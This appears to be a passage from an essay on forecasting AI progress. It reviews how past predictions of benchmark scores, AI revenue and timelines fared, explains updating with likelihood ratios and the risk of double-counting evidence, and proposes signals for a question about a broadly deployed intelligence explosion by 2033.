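The evidence on long-range forecasting is thin and mixed. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. In a later study, experts forecasting slow-moving political trends 25 years ahead achieved a Brier score of 0.07 (lower is better). But if the events happened only 8% of the time, anyone who gave every event an 8% chance would have scored about the same.

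Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. Good short-term forecasters also disagree about AI. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expects much more from it than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its survey on existential risk, so a good record on short-term questions isn't enough to tell which group is right about the long-term one.

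### How past forecasts of AI have done

In 2021, a group of forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The best score was then 6.9%. Their median forecast for 2025 was 52%, and one researcher who had expected slow progress called the forecast a big update. Their range was only about 40% to 60%, partly because the website limited how wide a range they could enter. By 2025, the best models scored over 97% on a 500-problem subset.

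More recent forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results for that year with the predictions of 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter or social media:

| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
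| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

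Half of these respondents expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not a typical group, but they still underestimated revenue by nearly half. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error, because the companies were already taking in about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But revenue grew almost fivefold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, which from that level would have brought it to $19 billion at most.

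The same pattern appeared the next year. One forecaster who had greatly underestimated revenue in 2025 predicted that the three companies' revenue would reach $110 billion by December 2026 and that the best ECI score would be 169. By September, the best score was 167, close to the forecast, but reported revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic alone was already about $135 billion.

Broader panels of experts have also been too cautious in forecasting benchmark scores. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from scores published soon after the survey that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

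The panel's views on time horizons have the same problem. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours. At a doubling every four months, that would reach eight hours in less than six months, so anyone who answered 2030 was in effect predicting that the trend would slow sharply.

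A result in mathematics may be a bigger surprise. The institute's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. If the proof stands, the 60% forecast scores a fairly good 0.16, though few of the experts probably expected an answer within about a year.

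*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. For instance, the best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, but the scenario had predicted 85%. Counting every prediction equally raises the estimated pace to 75%, but nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power, and AI Futures Project thought that gave the subject too much weight.

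They then used the 65% to adjust their dates. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, from 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the takeoff would run from the summer of 2027 to late 2028. They pushed their dates back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

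Nine months later they reversed direction. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI's speedup of its own development is five months ahead of the scenario. In February, the same team had judged the speedup to be behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Such a quick change shows that the speedup is hard to measure, and neither assessment deserves much confidence.

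### Whether the errors run one way

Most forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores and revenue and overestimated public concern. The software developers in METR's first trial also overestimated how much AI helped them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, suggests that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but become useful at the slower rate that people with long timelines predict. The higher-than-expected revenue doesn't fit this pattern, since customers presumably pay for usefulness.

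This might suggest raising the forecast for part A and lowering it for part C. On the previous section's middle view, raising A from 30% to 40% and cutting C from 30% to 20% lowers the chance of a yes only slightly, from 6.3% to 5.6%.

Neither correction has strong support, though. Someone who underestimated AI's ordinary pace could still be right about whether that pace will triple, as part A requires. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the results about as well as people who expected them later, so the results give little reason to prefer either group's timeline.

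For part C, very few forecasts of AI's effect on output have resolved. All the errors also come from a few years of a single investment boom. Forecasters who raise every number because the last few were too low might forecast too high when the boom ends.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Updating is easiest with odds. The forecaster estimates how likely the new evidence would be if a broadly deployed intelligence explosion happens by 2033 and how likely it would be if one does not, then multiplies the current odds by the ratio of the first to the second. For example, a probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9. If the evidence is three times as likely in the first case, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%.

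The absence of a signal is also evidence. Suppose a signal appears in 60% of cases that end in a yes and 20% of cases that end in a no. It is then absent in 40% of the yes cases and 80% of the no cases, a ratio of one half, so its absence lowers a 10% forecast to about 5%. Before the outcome is known, the average of the two possible new forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, is still 10%, so a forecaster who expects next year's forecast to be higher should raise this year's.

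The ratio has to be for the whole question. Suppose a measurement is 80% likely if part A will come true and 30% likely if it won't, which gives a ratio of 2.7 for part A. But in many of the cases where the test question resolves no, part A comes true and the economy doesn't respond, and the measurement is still 80% likely in those cases. With the previous section's illustrative inputs, the ratio for the whole question is only 1.9. The probability of part A rises from about 33% to 56%, while the forecast rises from 11% to 19%. On the same inputs, even certainty that part A will come true would raise the forecast to only about 34%.

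A second report of the same fact should not count in full again. Suppose someone at 10% reads a report that triples the odds, which takes them to 25%. If they then read a newspaper article about that report and triple the odds again, they reach 50%. The second update should instead depend on how much more likely the article was, given the report, in a world heading for an intelligence explosion than in one that isn't. If newspapers would cover the report 90% of the time in the first world and 75% of the time in the second, the ratio is 1.2, and the forecast goes from 25% to 29%.

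METR's investigation of Anthropic has created a risk of double-counting, because several forecasters have reacted to it. Lifland and colleagues responded by forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano and Patel also revised their expectations after the METR report. The 11% estimate already takes METR's finding into account. Tripling its odds for each of these three reactions would raise it to 77% by counting the same finding three more times.

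These people's reactions might still deserve a little weight, because they may interpret METR's data better than most readers can. Christiano's reaction deserves more weight than the AI Futures Project's, since he has long argued for a gradual takeoff and now thinks very rapid progress may be close. Zvi thinks many of these revisions are overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described much of what METR found. But outside confirmation is still worth something when the original source is a company trying to sell shares. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

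### What quiet years should do to the forecast

The probability that an event will happen by a deadline should usually fall as the deadline approaches and the event hasn't happened. If we make the simplest assumption, a constant yearly risk, an 11% chance over seven years is about 1.65% a year. After four years without the event, the chance for the remaining three is about 5%.

A constant risk suits events such as earthquakes, which can happen in any year with little warning. It is the wrong assumption for the test question, because world growth is very unlikely to jump to 10% in 2027 or 2028. AI first has to take over its own research, and then firms have to adopt the results. Most of the probability therefore belongs near the deadline. The last column below spreads the 11% in that way, with nothing in 2027 and 4.3 percentage points in 2033:

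| Forecast at the end of | Constant yearly risk | Risk concentrated near the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 11% | 11% |
| 2028 | 8% | 11% |
| 2030 | 5% | 9% |
| 2031 | 3% | 8% |
| 2032 | 2% | 5% |

These figures assume that the forecaster learns only that the question hasn't resolved yes. In practice, they will also know whether AI progress or economic growth is speeding up. Suppose that at the end of 2030 the ECI is still gaining 16 points a year and world growth is still 3%. If we would see this in 10% of the cases that resolve yes and 60% of those that resolve no, the forecast falls from 9% to under 2%. It falls less for anyone who expects an abrupt break, as Yudkowsky does. If AI research has visibly sped up, the forecast should rise, even though the deadline is closer.

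### Signals and thresholds

It helps to assign each signal a likelihood ratio in advance, because anyone who chooses the ratio after seeing the news can easily choose one that protects their existing view. METR ran its 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute partly because people who accept the same measurements disagree about what they imply.

The chances in this table are illustrative, like the inputs to the 11% itself. Each row starts from 11% and ignores the other rows.

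| Signal | Chance if the answer will be yes | Chance if it will be no | New forecast if it appears | New forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ECI gains 25 points within twelve months, by the end of 2029 | 60% | 25% | 23% | 6% |
| Outsiders confirm that AI does over half the research at a leading company, by the end of 2028 | 80% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| Outsiders find that AI has doubled the pace at a second leading company, by the end of 2028 | 60% | 30% | 20% | 7% |
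| AI companies' annual revenue passes $1 trillion, by the end of 2028 | 40% | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| World output grows by 5% in a year without a preceding slump, by the end of 2031 | 60% | 10% | 43% | 5% |

A sixth signal can only lower the forecast. If the United States and China both imposed binding limits on how fast companies can develop new models, the forecast should fall from 11% to about 3%, in line with the earlier assumption that a serious slowdown would cut the probability by three quarters.

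Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking long timelines if AI's share of research reaches 50%, or if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. They also warn that more automation may only keep progress at its present pace as ideas get harder to find, so the table treats the 50% signal as fairly likely even if there is no broadly deployed intelligence explosion by 2033. If companies refuse to let outsiders in, not seeing the signal should hardly change the forecast.

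Growth has the largest effect because it comes last in the chain. Revenue is more informative than survey measures of adoption, which will probably keep rising whether or not there is an explosion. A member of the AI Futures Project would also take notice if revenue from AI coding seemed likely to exceed the combined income of all software engineers.

The first three signals measure much the same thing, so their ratios shouldn't be multiplied. Multiplying them would raise the forecast from 11% to 49%. If the ECI has already jumped, confirmation from inside two companies is unsurprising, so a combined ratio of about 3, which gives 27%, would be more reasonable.

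The table omits time horizons, which were the main measure of AI progress until recently. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* points out that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. The ECI may also stop working as benchmarks saturate. According to Zvi, OpenAI has proposed publishing how its models' perplexity changes over time as an alternative. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it has no maximum score, but the link between better prediction and better research is uncertain.

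Companies' own statements about AI self-improvement are weaker evidence. *2027*, a personal blog by The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI has classed its Astra 6.2 model as "High" for AI self-improvement, and that one of Google's founders has said the company is starting to get on the self-improvement "treadmill". A forecaster who has already accounted for the faster progress behind such statements should raise the probability very little because of them.

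### Common mistakes

Ord listed fourteen common mistakes about AI timelines in an interview released in August 2026, and several concern how people interpret signals. One is to treat the current benchmark as the last one AI will need to pass. AI has repeatedly mastered tests it once failed, and people have then found another ability it lacks. This might happen once more or ten more times. Another mistake is to assume the inputs to AI development will keep growing at the same rate. Companies have expanded their computing power partly by spending more and by taking chips from other uses, and neither can continue indefinitely.

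People also use the same words for different events. Lifland and colleagues' title says that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all, but their forecast is for AI systems so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI. Such systems could arrive in 2027 and the test question could still resolve no. Summaries can mislead too. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticizes the Forecasting Research Institute's blog post on AI forecasting for giving a very different account from its full report.

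Ord's warning against confusing intelligence with capability matters most for part C. He compares a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to a brilliant graduate, who would still start in an entry-level job. Running a large company or a law practice takes experience of its culture, clients and crises, and running more copies of a system can't give it experience of events that haven't happened yet. He guesses that this could delay senior-level work by six months to twenty years, depending on the job. In the worked path, the systems arrive in 2031, so a delay of more than about two years in many jobs would be enough to make the answer to part C no.

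Forecasts can also change what happens. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic ones attract money and talent, which may speed AI up. A frightening forecast might lead governments to slow it down, which would worsen the forecaster's score. It helps to record one probability that assumes no intervention and another that allows for it, as with the 11% and 8% in the previous section. But Sempere points out that if governments do intervene, nobody can score the first number.

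Sempere's deeper worry is that the truth may not be among the possibilities anyone is considering. Few people who thought about AI risk in the 2010s expected large language models, and careful updating between their existing theories would not have changed that. Sempere cites a review of past futurists by Dan Luu, who found that the worst predictors applied one big idea to every subject and seldom examined their misses, while the better ones knew their subject in detail and learned from their errors. If events keep happening that were unlikely under all three views behind the 11%, changing the weights won't fix the forecast, and a new view has to be added to the table.
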